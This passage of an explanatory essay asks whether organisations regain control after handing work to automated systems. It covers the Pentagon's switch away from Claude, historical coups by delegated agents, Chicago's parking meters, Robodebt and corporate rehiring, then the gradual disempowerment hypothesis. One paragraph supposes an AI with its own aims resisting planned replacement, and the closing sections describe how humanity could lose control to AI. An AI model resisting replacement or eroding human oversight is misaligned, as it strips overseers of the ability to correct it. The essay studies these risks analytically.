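| Users' preferences | Many managers wanted it gone | A minor factor | Many users wanted to keep it |
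| Law | Old convictions depended on it; procurement rules slowed the purchase | Yearly changes in tax law took priority | Lawsuits left the outcome uncertain |
| Lack of an alternative | The Post Office failed to build one | No ready-made product does the job | Rivals were behind at first but caught up |

The bottom row, whether a replacement was available, probably matters most. The Pentagon faced angry users, a court defeat and software that it had to rebuild during a war, but it still finished the removal in seven months because several companies were selling models that could do roughly the same work. The Post Office had the support of the public, Parliament and most of its own managers, but it had no replacement to install. Certification and users' preferences can add months to a removal, while the lack of an alternative has added decades in the case of the tax file.

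A system's age also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of lacking an alternative. Claude had been in military systems for two years at most, while Horizon has been in branches for 27 years and the Master File has been running for about 60. Under Collingridge's dilemma, the oldest system should be the hardest to remove. If the Pentagon had tried to remove Claude after twenty years, it might have found that no rival still fitted. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as all three are well known because they went badly.

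The Pentagon also had a leader willing to accept the switching costs. Hegseth gave an order and a date, and one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Nobody put the IRS under similar pressure to finish, and every year it had a good reason to do something else first. An order from the top can overcome switching costs, but it does not show that the switch was worth it, and many of those who carried out Hegseth's order thought it was not.

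None of this returned operational control to people. Governments have ended some automated systems outright, but the Pentagon switched suppliers, to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It now wants several suppliers at once because Michael thinks relying on a single model was a mistake. One official quoted in Air Force Times, who thought the move away from Claude was wasteful, said some staff did go back for a while to searching large datasets by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. By September, ChatGPT and Grok were available on the military's general AI platform, and one official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once.

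## What happened when control was ceded to soldiers, companies and contractors?

The IRS's taxpayer file, the oldest system that governments have struggled to replace, has been running for about sixty years. People have been ceding control to other people for far longer, so older cases can show how such arrangements turn out over a century or more. Kings gave armies to their officials and cities gave water pipes to companies because somebody else could do the job better or sooner, or would pay for the right to do it. Managers buy software for much the same reasons.

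### Kings who kept only the title

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Its kings left the royal household to an official called the *mayor of the palace*. Over time they also let the mayor run the administration, hand out royal land and lead the army. In return, the government could function even when the king was a child, as several were.

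At first a king could still do without a mayor. When the mayor of Burgundy died in 626, the region's nobles said they did not want another, and King Chlothar II dealt with them directly. This became much harder after Chlothar's son Dagobert died in 639. The mayors had been using royal land to reward their own followers, so a king who wanted to rule for himself had little left to offer supporters. Childeric II tried to rule for himself in the 670s, and a group of nobles murdered him.

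When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel was secure enough to leave the throne empty. His sons faced revolts and put Childeric III on the throne in 743, presumably to make their own rule look lawful. In 751 one of them, Pepin the Short, asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope said no. Pepin took the title and sent Childeric to a monastery, and the Merovingians never regained the throne.

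The Merovingian kings kept their formal authority for about a century after they began to lose operational control. How helpless they were is less certain. The famous description of them travelling by ox cart comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pepin's son Charlemagne, who had good reason to make the old dynasty look useless.

### Soldiers who saw their replacement coming

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, did not trust the troops he had inherited. He bought young Turkic slaves, trained them as cavalry and freed them. These soldiers, called *mamluks*, had no relatives or land in Egypt and depended on him for everything. They were also very good fighters, and in 1250 they helped defeat a French crusade and capture King Louis IX.

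By then al-Salih was dead, and the mamluks had been more loyal to him than to his family. His son Turanshah began giving important posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250, within a month of the king's capture. They soon made one of their own commanders sultan, with a child from the old dynasty as a figurehead. Al-Salih's relatives in Syria invaded the following winter and lost. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. They too kept buying soldiers, and in 1382 mamluks of mostly Circassian origin took the sultanate from the Turkic ones.

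Turanshah had the right to appoint whomever he liked, but he used it before he had another army to protect him. The Ottoman sultans later had the same trouble with the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had also begun as slave soldiers. Selim III built a new army to reduce his dependence on them, and they helped depose him in 1807. Mahmud II first spent years securing the loyalty of the artillery. When the Janissaries revolted in 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps.

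### The East India Company had two masters

The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. The Company later defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II and his allies, and in 1765 he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year but stopped paying within a decade. It spent much of the tax money on an army of mostly Indian soldiers, which conquered more of India. The emperors never recovered control, and the British exiled the last one in 1858.

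Parliament had also let the Company acquire an empire. This brought trade and, for a few years, an annual payment of £400,000, without Parliament having to govern India itself. But Parliament did much better at getting control back. When the Company needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament made it accept some supervision. An act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board. Its charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used the 1813 renewal to end the Company's monopoly of trade with India and the 1833 renewal to end its trading altogether.

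In May 1857 some of the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. About 6,000 British people died. A rough estimate from poor population figures puts Indian deaths at 800,000 or more, including those from the famines and epidemics that followed. Parliament then transferred the Company's territories to the Crown from 1 November 1858. Most of the Company's officials kept their jobs under the Crown. The Company's shareholders kept receiving dividends out of Indian taxes until the government bought them out in 1874 for £12 million.

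The 1857 revolt completed Britain's 85-year recovery of control from the East India Company. Britain succeeded because it had kept its own army and because the Company regularly needed something from Parliament. For Indians, the change in 1858 replaced one foreign ruler with another, and they did not regain control until 1947.

### Chicago's parking meters

On 2 December 2008, Chicago announced that it would lease its 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years. The city council approved the lease two days later by 40 votes to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters* (2009).

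The city received $1.157 billion in the middle of a recession. Mayor Richard M. Daley's chief of staff said the city might otherwise have had to cut thousands of police officers or services such as snow removal, the Daily Herald reported in *City officials bungled parking meter deal*. According to the Metropolitan Planning Council's *Innovative Infrastructure Delivery*, the city used all of the money to plug its budget and invested none in infrastructure.

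The inspector general thought the price far too low. The office's middle estimate was that keeping the meters on the same terms would have been worth about $2.13 billion to the city, $974 million more than it got. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory on the City’s Monitoring of Concessionaire Agreements* (2024) repeats that estimate.

The phrase "on the same terms" matters because the lease included steep increases in parking charges. WBEZ's *Parking meter deal keeps on giving for private investors, not Chicago taxpayers* (2023) reports that Daley and the council leased the meters because they were afraid to raise the charges themselves. Drivers paid $23.8 million in 2008. At a discount rate of 5%, 75 years of payments at that level would have been worth only about $460 million, before running costs. The lease was worth more to the city than leaving the charges alone, but less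 than raising them and keeping the money.

Such a long lease is also easy to undervalue. A dollar due in fifty years is worth about nine cents today at a discount rate of 5%, and less than one cent at 10%. Daley left office in 2011, 72 years before the lease ends in 2083.

Chicago kept much of its formal authority over its parking meters. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Description of City's Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession* (2012) lists powers to set charges and hours and to add or remove spaces. But the city must compensate the company for taking a space out of service, even for a sewer repair or a street festival. These "true-up" payments totaled $78.8 million in the first twelve full years, according to WBEZ.

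The company also claimed $322 million because the city had removed meters and relaxed enforcement during the pandemic. WTTW News' *Final Tally* (2025) puts the eventual cost to the city at $25.2 million, including a $15.5 million settlement and $7.2 million in legal costs. City officials said the same changes had earned the city $26.2 million, so it roughly broke even after a five-year dispute.

Chicago has improved the terms of its parking meter lease but has not ended it. In 2013 it gave the company longer paid hours in many places in exchange for free Sunday parking in the neighbourhoods and lower compensation payments from the city. The Metropolitan Planning Council estimated the saving at $25 million a year. "We cannot turn back the clock and undo the parking meter deal," Mayor Rahm Emanuel said in a City of Chicago statement (2013). A lawyer tried to have the lease declared illegal,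 but Emanuel's administration defended it in court and won.

### An offer to buy the meters back

Chicago had a chance to recover its parking meters when the investors put them up for sale in 2024. The city bid $3.2 billion for the remaining 57 years, nearly three times what it had received for the original 75 years, and then withdrew. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago mayor defends handling of failed parking meter bid amid transparency concerns* (2026) puts the bid above $3.3 billion, about $800 million more than the offer from Stonepeak, an investment firm.

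Withdrawing was probably sensible. At 5% interest, borrowing $3.2 billion would cost $160 million a year, more than the $150.9 million the meters took in during 2023 before expenses. The investors' profits are also smaller than people in Chicago tend to assume. Reports that the investors recouped their money within about a decade seem to count revenue rather than profit. In 2022 the meters took in $140.4 million, of which the investors received $28.7 million.

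In September 2026 the council voted 46 to 3 to let Stonepeak buy the meters for $2.53 billion, according to WTTW News' *Chicago’s Parking Meters Have Been Sold, Again. Here’s What to Know* (2026). The lease required the council's approval for any sale, which gave the city some bargaining power. Stonepeak agreed to pay the city $75 million when the sale closes and 5% of its profits after that. The city expects the profit share to bring in about $6.6 million a year, almost exactly what it had paid in true-up payments in an average year. Some council members also refused to approve the sale while Stonepeak owned an airline that flew deportees for the US government, and Stonepeak announced the airline's sale a day before the vote. But the council had a deadline, and city officials warned that missing it could cost millions in arbitration, according to Kwon and Turtinen's *Chicago parking meter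 vote expected Friday* (2026).

### Services that came back

Most contracts for local services are much shorter than Chicago's lease, and governments often end them. *Insourcing and outsourcing* (Warner and Hefetz, 2012) used surveys of US local governments covering 67 services and found that, between 2002 and 2007, governments took services back in-house about as often as they newly contracted them out. They seem to have taken services back mainly because contractors didn't save money or were hard to monitor. Some governments had split a service between a contractor and their own staff, which kept up competition and left them able to take over if the contract failed.

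The surveys did not ask about returns directly, so researchers inferred them by comparing a government's answers in different years. If an official ticked the wrong box in one survey, the service would seem to have moved when it had not. Such mistakes add false moves in both directions, which may partly explain why the two totals are so close. The data are also incomplete because usually only 1,200 to 1,600 governments reply to the surveys, which go to every US county and every city of more than 2,500 people (Warner and Aldag, 2018, *Results of ICMA's 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey*).

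More than 2,000 governments replied to the survey in 2017. Those with more capacity to provide services themselves were more likely to have taken some back. Quality and cost were again the main reasons, while debt and union membership made no measurable difference. Taking back a service seems to be a fairly ordinary management decision for a government that still has people who can run it.

Water supply is a harder test, because a city cannot go a day without it. In 1985 Paris gave two private companies 25-year contracts to distribute its water. It let the contracts run out at the end of 2009, and a public operator, Eau de Paris, took over the next day. The city reported savings of €35 million in the first year, partly because the new operator did not have to earn a profit, and it cut the price of water by 8% in 2011. The city had spent about two years preparing, moved the companies' staff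 onto its own payroll and built new billing systems. It helped that Paris still owned the pipes, that a company it controlled already produced the water, and that it did not have to compensate the distributors for ending their contracts early.

Berlin had to pay about €1.2 billion in 2012 and 2013 to buy back the 49.9% of its water company that it had sold to private investors in 1999. Atlanta ended a 20-year water contract in 2003, after four years, because the savings were smaller than promised and repairs were slow. Campaigners for public water have counted 235 cases in 37 countries of water services returning to public control between 2000 and 2015. Their list cannot show how often cities wanted control back but failed to get it.

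### Why the famous cases mislead

The historical cases look much worse than the municipal ones, partly because of how people choose cases. Historians write more about generals who seized the throne than about the hundreds who commanded an army for twenty years and retired. Suppose that rulers and governments cede control 1,000 times and lose it permanently in 100 of those cases. If historians cover half of the losses but only 1% of the rest, a reader will find 50 losses and 9 other cases, and permanent loss will seem to happen about 85% of the time instead of 10%. Chicago's lease is famous for the same reason, while many other city contracts are unknown outside their cities.

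Surveys of local governments err in the other direction, overstating how often control is recovered. They cover services that a city can contract out without endangering itself, under contracts that usually include terms for ending them. They also leave out rulers who lost power entirely, who can't be surveyed. The real recovery rate for key resources probably lies between the two, but nobody has assembled a fair sample to estimate it from.

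### Agents with ambitions, and systems without staff

The coups of 751 and 1250 are poor guides to what ordinary software will do. Pepin wanted to be king and the mamluks wanted to keep their posts, but Horizon had no aims and did not resist the Post Office's attempts to replace it. The coups would be more relevant to an AI system that had aims of its own and could tell that somebody planned to replace it. Its owners would be in Turanshah's position, and would need a working alternative before they revealed their plans.

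Some of the older history applies to automated systems even if they have no ambition. The mayors controlled the land that a king needed to win supporters, much as Fujitsu held the error logs that subpostmasters needed to challenge Horizon. In both cases, the party that took over the work also gained what others needed to take back control. Software suppliers also have their own interests. A supplier with a long contract can demand compensation for every change, as Chicago's investors did, though a government can bargain with it or buy it out.

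Control is harder to take back from an automated system than from a contractor. When the Crown took over the East India Company's officials in 1858, and Paris took over the water companies' staff in 2010, most of the people doing the work stayed in place. When a benefits agency ends a software contract after twenty years, the supplier has programmers but no caseworkers to transfer. The frequent returns in Warner and Hefetz's data are therefore better evidence about switching suppliers than about taking the work back fully.

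## When have people taken control back from automated systems?

Governments, a navy and several companies have taken work back from automated systems, although dropping decision software does not give an agency the caseworkers to replace it. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that nobody reverses a handover, but in several of them people took back less than the headlines suggested.

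### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry.

A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing in the second half and correctly received A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The software would treat the student as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. If that income was too high for any payment, the agency would demand A$6,500 that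 the student did not owe.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that the academic year does not match the tax year. Anyone who disputed a debt had to prove it wrong, often with payslips that were several years old. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for an inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million.

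The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept the scheme running for almost three more years. Tribunals had ruled against income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method.

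Two women, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government reduced the first woman's debt to zero before the court could rule on it. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and a few days later it conceded that the second woman's debt was unlawful.

In 2020 the government cancelled the debts that were based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action. The New Daily (2023) valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. About 400,000 people shared A$112 million in compensation, an average of about A$280 each. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

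Caseworkers did not take over Robodebt's workload, and they didn't have to, because the government could stop chasing old debts without interrupting anyone's benefits. They could have handled roughly 2% of the load, since they had followed up about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, which sent out about 20,000 letters a week at its height. Robodebt was much easier to end than Horizon, which post offices need in order to open.

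### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score.

The software helped choose whom to investigate, but officials and judges caused much of the harm. If parents had not paid a small share of the childcare costs themselves, or could not prove that they had, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had missed €200 of its own contribution might have to repay €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

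Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the office €2.75 million. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 each.

The tax office also stopped using the model. This returned little operational control to people, because officials had already been making the final decisions. Human review of each flagged case had not protected the parents, and the all-or-nothing rule had to change as well.

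### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University found 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022, *Automating Public Services*). Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. By purpose, 32 were used in policing and the courts, and 12 to detect benefit fraud. The Dutch case the group studied in depth was System Risk Indication, a different fraud-detection system from the childcare model. A court found in 2020 that System Risk Indication violated human rights.

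Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had been in use. Governments dropped another 12 during development or after a pilot, and the remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on police use of facial recognition. So in about half the cases, control was never fully handed over.

| Reason for the cancellation | Systems (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
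| Campaigners criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |

Most of these reasons overlap, since one system could have several. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans, so courts played a smaller role than the total suggests. Outside pressure was common once a system was running. Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had received critical press coverage. Redden and colleagues concluded that challenging a system already in place takes a lot of work and money.

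The study's detailed cases include nine systems that public bodies used or tried out before stopping. By the study's dates, these lasted two to eleven years, with a median of four. One was Michigan's software for unemployment benefits, which from 2013 accused people of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong. In 2015 it stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own, but kept it for other work. Michigan had cut about a third of the agency's staff when the software arrived, so it was able to take back control even after large layoffs, though only over one kind of decision.

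This study cannot establish how often governments reverse a handover. Few governments publish a register of the automated systems they use, so the 31 cancellations could be a large share or a tiny one. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, so they were more likely to find scandals than systems that an office quietly retired. Some reversals are temporary. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022.

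### Sextants and throttles

Naval officers used to find their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. As satellite navigation spread, the US Naval Academy cut this training in the late 1990s. It brought the training back in 2015, mainly because an enemy might jam the satellite signals or hack a ship's computers.

Students received about three hours of instruction. A skilled navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver is accurate to within a few metres. The Navy never intended to give up satellites, and the training provided only a limited manual backup. The Navy also had help that other organisations might lack, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation.

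The Navy's other well-known reversal followed an accident on 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore and ten sailors died. The crew controlled the destroyer's steering and engine speed with touchscreens. Minutes before the collision, the captain ordered them to move the speed control to a second console, and they moved the steering there too without realising it. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering. The crew then slowed one propeller but not the other, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path.

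In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, criticised the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely, Task & Purpose reported. With physical throttles, sailors can see and feel whether both propellers are set to the same speed. Sailors overwhelmingly preferred them in a survey, and the Navy decided to fit them to its destroyers, starting with USS Ramage in the summer of 2020, according to TechSpot.

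The Navy's new throttles replaced a confusing way of controlling the ship with a clearer one. Sailors had been steering the McCain throughout, although people often cite the throttles as a retreat from automation. The case is still useful because the Navy took three years to begin replacing a control that sailors disliked and that had contributed to ten deaths.

### Tesla, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

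In 2017 Tesla tried to build its Model 3 car in an unusually automated factory. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year but made fewer than 5,000 in the whole last quarter. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, later said the company had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts that did not work. One robot struggled to pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats that sat on top of the battery packs. After tests showed that the mats made no audible difference, Tesla removed both the mats and the robot.

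Musk wrote in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla built another assembly line in a large tent, with more manual work, and made 5,000 cars in the last week of June. People permanently took back some assembly tasks, while robots continued to do most of the welding.

According to Gizmodo, the Swedish payments company Klarna shrank from 3,800 to 2,000 employees as it stopped replacing people who left, and it said that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch. The company equated this to the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and the company began recruiting people for customer service.

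This was a much smaller change than it sounded. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing a system in which people could log in and work remotely, and that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna already used through other companies. Many of the new jobs would then replace existing ones. The chatbot's share of the work does not seem to have fallen either. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, reports in *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* that by early 2026 Klarna was describing its AI as equivalent to more than 850 agents.

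Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to replace workers with a voice bot before the staff had left. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because the new bot was answering customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to take. The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

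In August the bank apologised. It told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that the 45 roles "were not redundant", and let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. A year later, Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs so far that year, by the union's count. The bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. The reversal did not stop the bank from cutting more jobs. But these cuts were mostly in technology and not all because of AI, so they do not show that the 45 staff eventually lost their jobs.

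### How common is rehiring?

Several surveys in 2026 suggest that reversals like these are widespread. In one by SHL, a company that sells tests for job applicants, 19.1% of US workers said that AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Across the United States and Britain, the figure was 16%. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the survey as an online poll of 2,036 employed adults, about half in each country.

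The American figure cannot be right if respondents took the question literally. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19.1% of them is about 30 million people. But US employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts from the start of 2025 to October 2026, according to figures Hong gives from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Challenger misses cuts that employers don't announce or that they attribute to something else, but it is very unlikely to miss 99% of the cuts caused by AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of a task that AI took over for a while.

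The recruitment company Robert Half asked a more useful question and found that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI said they later had to restore the same or similar jobs. Of these managers, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI lacked, and 38% said it needed more human checking than expected. But 39% mentioned growing demand, which can lead a firm to hire even if its AI works well. The 32% also includes managers who restored only a few jobs, so a manager whose company cut 500 and restored five would count.

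Both SHL and Robert Half profit when companies hire. Forrester, a consultancy, reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. It expects companies to quietly reverse half of those cuts by hiring workers abroad or on lower pay, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). That would put people back in control of the work, though often not the people who lost their jobs.

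Bussewitz (2026), in an Associated Press article for workers whose former employers want them back, says more cautiously that it is hard to know how often such reversals happen. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about them. But Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI tools for quality control fell short. It also credited AI with part of its gains in quality, so the engineers supplemented the AI rather than replacing it.

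The surveys measured rehiring at a single point in time, so they do not show whether the restored jobs lasted. Meanwhile, Hong reports that employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, up from 54,836 in all of 2025.

### What the reversals have in common

| Case | Time in use | What people took back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Four years | Full return for one decision, though most of the work ended | A court case |
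| Dutch childcare benefits | Several years | Little, since officials already made the final decisions | Press, parliament and a regulator |
| Michigan fraud findings | Two years | Full return for one decision | Lawsuits and reviews |
| Celestial navigation | Nearly twenty years | Manual fallback | Fear of an attack |
| Destroyer throttles | About a year on the McCain | Nothing, since sailors were already steering | A fatal collision |
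| Tesla | Under a year | Full return for some tasks | Missed production targets |
| Klarna | About 15 months | Full return for a small share of the work | Poor service |
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks | 45 jobs, before the handover was complete | A union and rising calls |

In these cases, people permanently took back some decisions, whereas the Pentagon only switched suppliers with Claude. But they took back only parts of a job, and no organisation in the table gave up automation altogether.

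In every case except celestial navigation, the technology had performed badly. In all of them, someone could still do the work. Klarna had thousands of outsourced agents, the bank's staff were at their desks, and Tesla could hire people for an assembly line. The Navy, which had gone longest without practice, restored the least. These cases therefore include no example of an organisation rebuilding a whole workforce after the skill had gone.

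Visible harm and identifiable victims were not always enough to make an organisation take back control. Newspapers were reporting on Robodebt's victims by the end of 2016, but the Australian government continued the scheme until it faced defeat in court. Tesla cut back its automation within months, without a court case, because it was losing money on every car it failed to build. The difference probably lies in who lost money. The government collected money from its mistake at the expense of benefit recipients, so someone outside the agency had to stop it. A union with access to a tribunal also forced Commonwealth Bank to reverse its decision, and did so much faster because its members could see the calls coming in.

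### Why these cases say little about systems that work

Returning work from software to people is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose manual work is worth 10 million a year to an agency, and switching back costs 4 million a year. If the software does 5 million of harm a year, switching back gains 15 million, so the agency should do it. If the software is worth 8 million a year, switching back gains only 2 million, so the agency should keep the software. Removing the harmful software shows that the agency can act when the gain is large. It doesn't show what the agency would do with the software worth 8 million, or with software worth 12 million, which nobody would want to remove because of its performance.

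A system that works well also makes it harder to return to manual work later. People usually discover bad software within a few years, while the old staff are still there. Suppose instead that an agency has software worth 12 million that runs well for twenty years. The staff leave, and the manual work they could have done deteriorates until it would be worth only 6 million, while returning to it would cost 8 million a year. If a change in the law then made the software worthless, the agency would still lose 2 million a year by going back. If the law had changed in the software's second year, going back would have gained the agency 6 million.

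People sometimes limit a technology that works, for reasons other than performance. Many of the bans on facial recognition rested partly on objections to surveillance, which better accuracy would not resolve. But most of the cities that passed them acted before their police depended on the technology, when a ban caused little disruption. Celestial navigation is the only case in the table where an organisation took anything back from a technology that worked well and that it had relied on for years. The Navy gave each student three hours of training in it and continued to navigate mainly by satellite.

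## Could many small handovers leave humanity permanently without control?

The Australian government ended Robodebt because of a court case, and Commonwealth Bank kept its call-centre staff because of a union. In both cases, outsiders had enough power to make an organisation reverse its decision. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that people could lose their influence to AI step by step, including the influence of outsiders like these. If a union's members lose their jobs and courts come to rely on AI themselves, each handover could weaken the people who might have reversed the others.

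The hypothesis requires permanent disempowerment, for which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. A country could meet both conditions while still holding elections, or automate most of its work without meeting either.

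### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the argument from six claims:

1. Markets, governments and other institutions mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep institutions that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
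4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence over one institution makes losses elsewhere more likely.
6. Together, the losses could leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the least familiar. People in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money because they are paid for their own work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. Nobody has to design such an economy to serve people, because people do most of the producing and buying.

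Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *Rentier states*, which rely on oil or similar income, need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. If taxes on wages supplied 80% of a government's revenue, a strike that stopped half the country's work would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies supplied 95% and wages only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces might not need their cooperation.

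Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with those communities. AI that writes, recommends and even consumes cultural material could keep such a belief alive without human followers.

### Four incentives to adopt AI

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody sets out to give up control. They list four incentives that push an economy towards AI, including competitive pressure, scale and gaps in regulation. The evidence so far suggests that competitive pressure is real but often slow to drive holdouts out of business. AI is easier to scale because training a new specialist takes years, while copying software takes only computing power. Regulation also favours AI, because employers must pay payroll taxes and meet minimum-wage and safety rules for human workers, and these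 have few equivalents for AI.

The fourth is *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose a qualification costs a student 100,000 and would raise their income by 12,000 a year. If the job lasts thirty years, the qualification returns 360,000. If the student expects AI to take over the job after eight years, the expected return is only 96,000, less than the qualification costs, so the student chooses something else.

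A wrong forecast can have the same effect. If the AI took twenty years to arrive, the qualification would have returned 240,000, but by then employers would be short of trained people and keener to buy the AI. An institution could therefore lose its ability to do the work manually before automating anything. Kulveit and colleagues offer no data on how often people make this choice, though applications to training courses would be a fairly easy place to look.

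Governments have further reasons to adopt AI. They fear falling behind other states, they want cheaper administration, and AI officials would not take bribes or build up a following of their own. Rulers would also benefit from officials who cannot refuse an order, but this would remove a safeguard for everyone else.

### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy because AI activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

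Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After thirty years, their income is 2.4 times what it was but only 14% of the total. Few would feel that anything had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them.

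Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who receive 14% of income have less power to stop their share from falling further. But it doesn't have to, and someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept relative disempowerment.

### Do the losses feed on one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on institutions to check each other shifts the burden from one to another. For instance, if AI takes people's wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to support the state through taxes would then depend on it for their living, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could also use that power to decide what they may say.

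These examples show that one loss can cause another, but how far the losses go depends on the strength of the effect. Suppose AI reduces people's influence over the economy by 10 points out of 100. Each point lost there removes half a point of their influence over the state, and each point lost over the state removes another half a point in the economy. The extra losses shrink each time round, and the totals settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If each point lost removes nine-tenths of a point, the totals settle at about 53 and 47. If it removes a full point or more, the losses continue until nothing is left.

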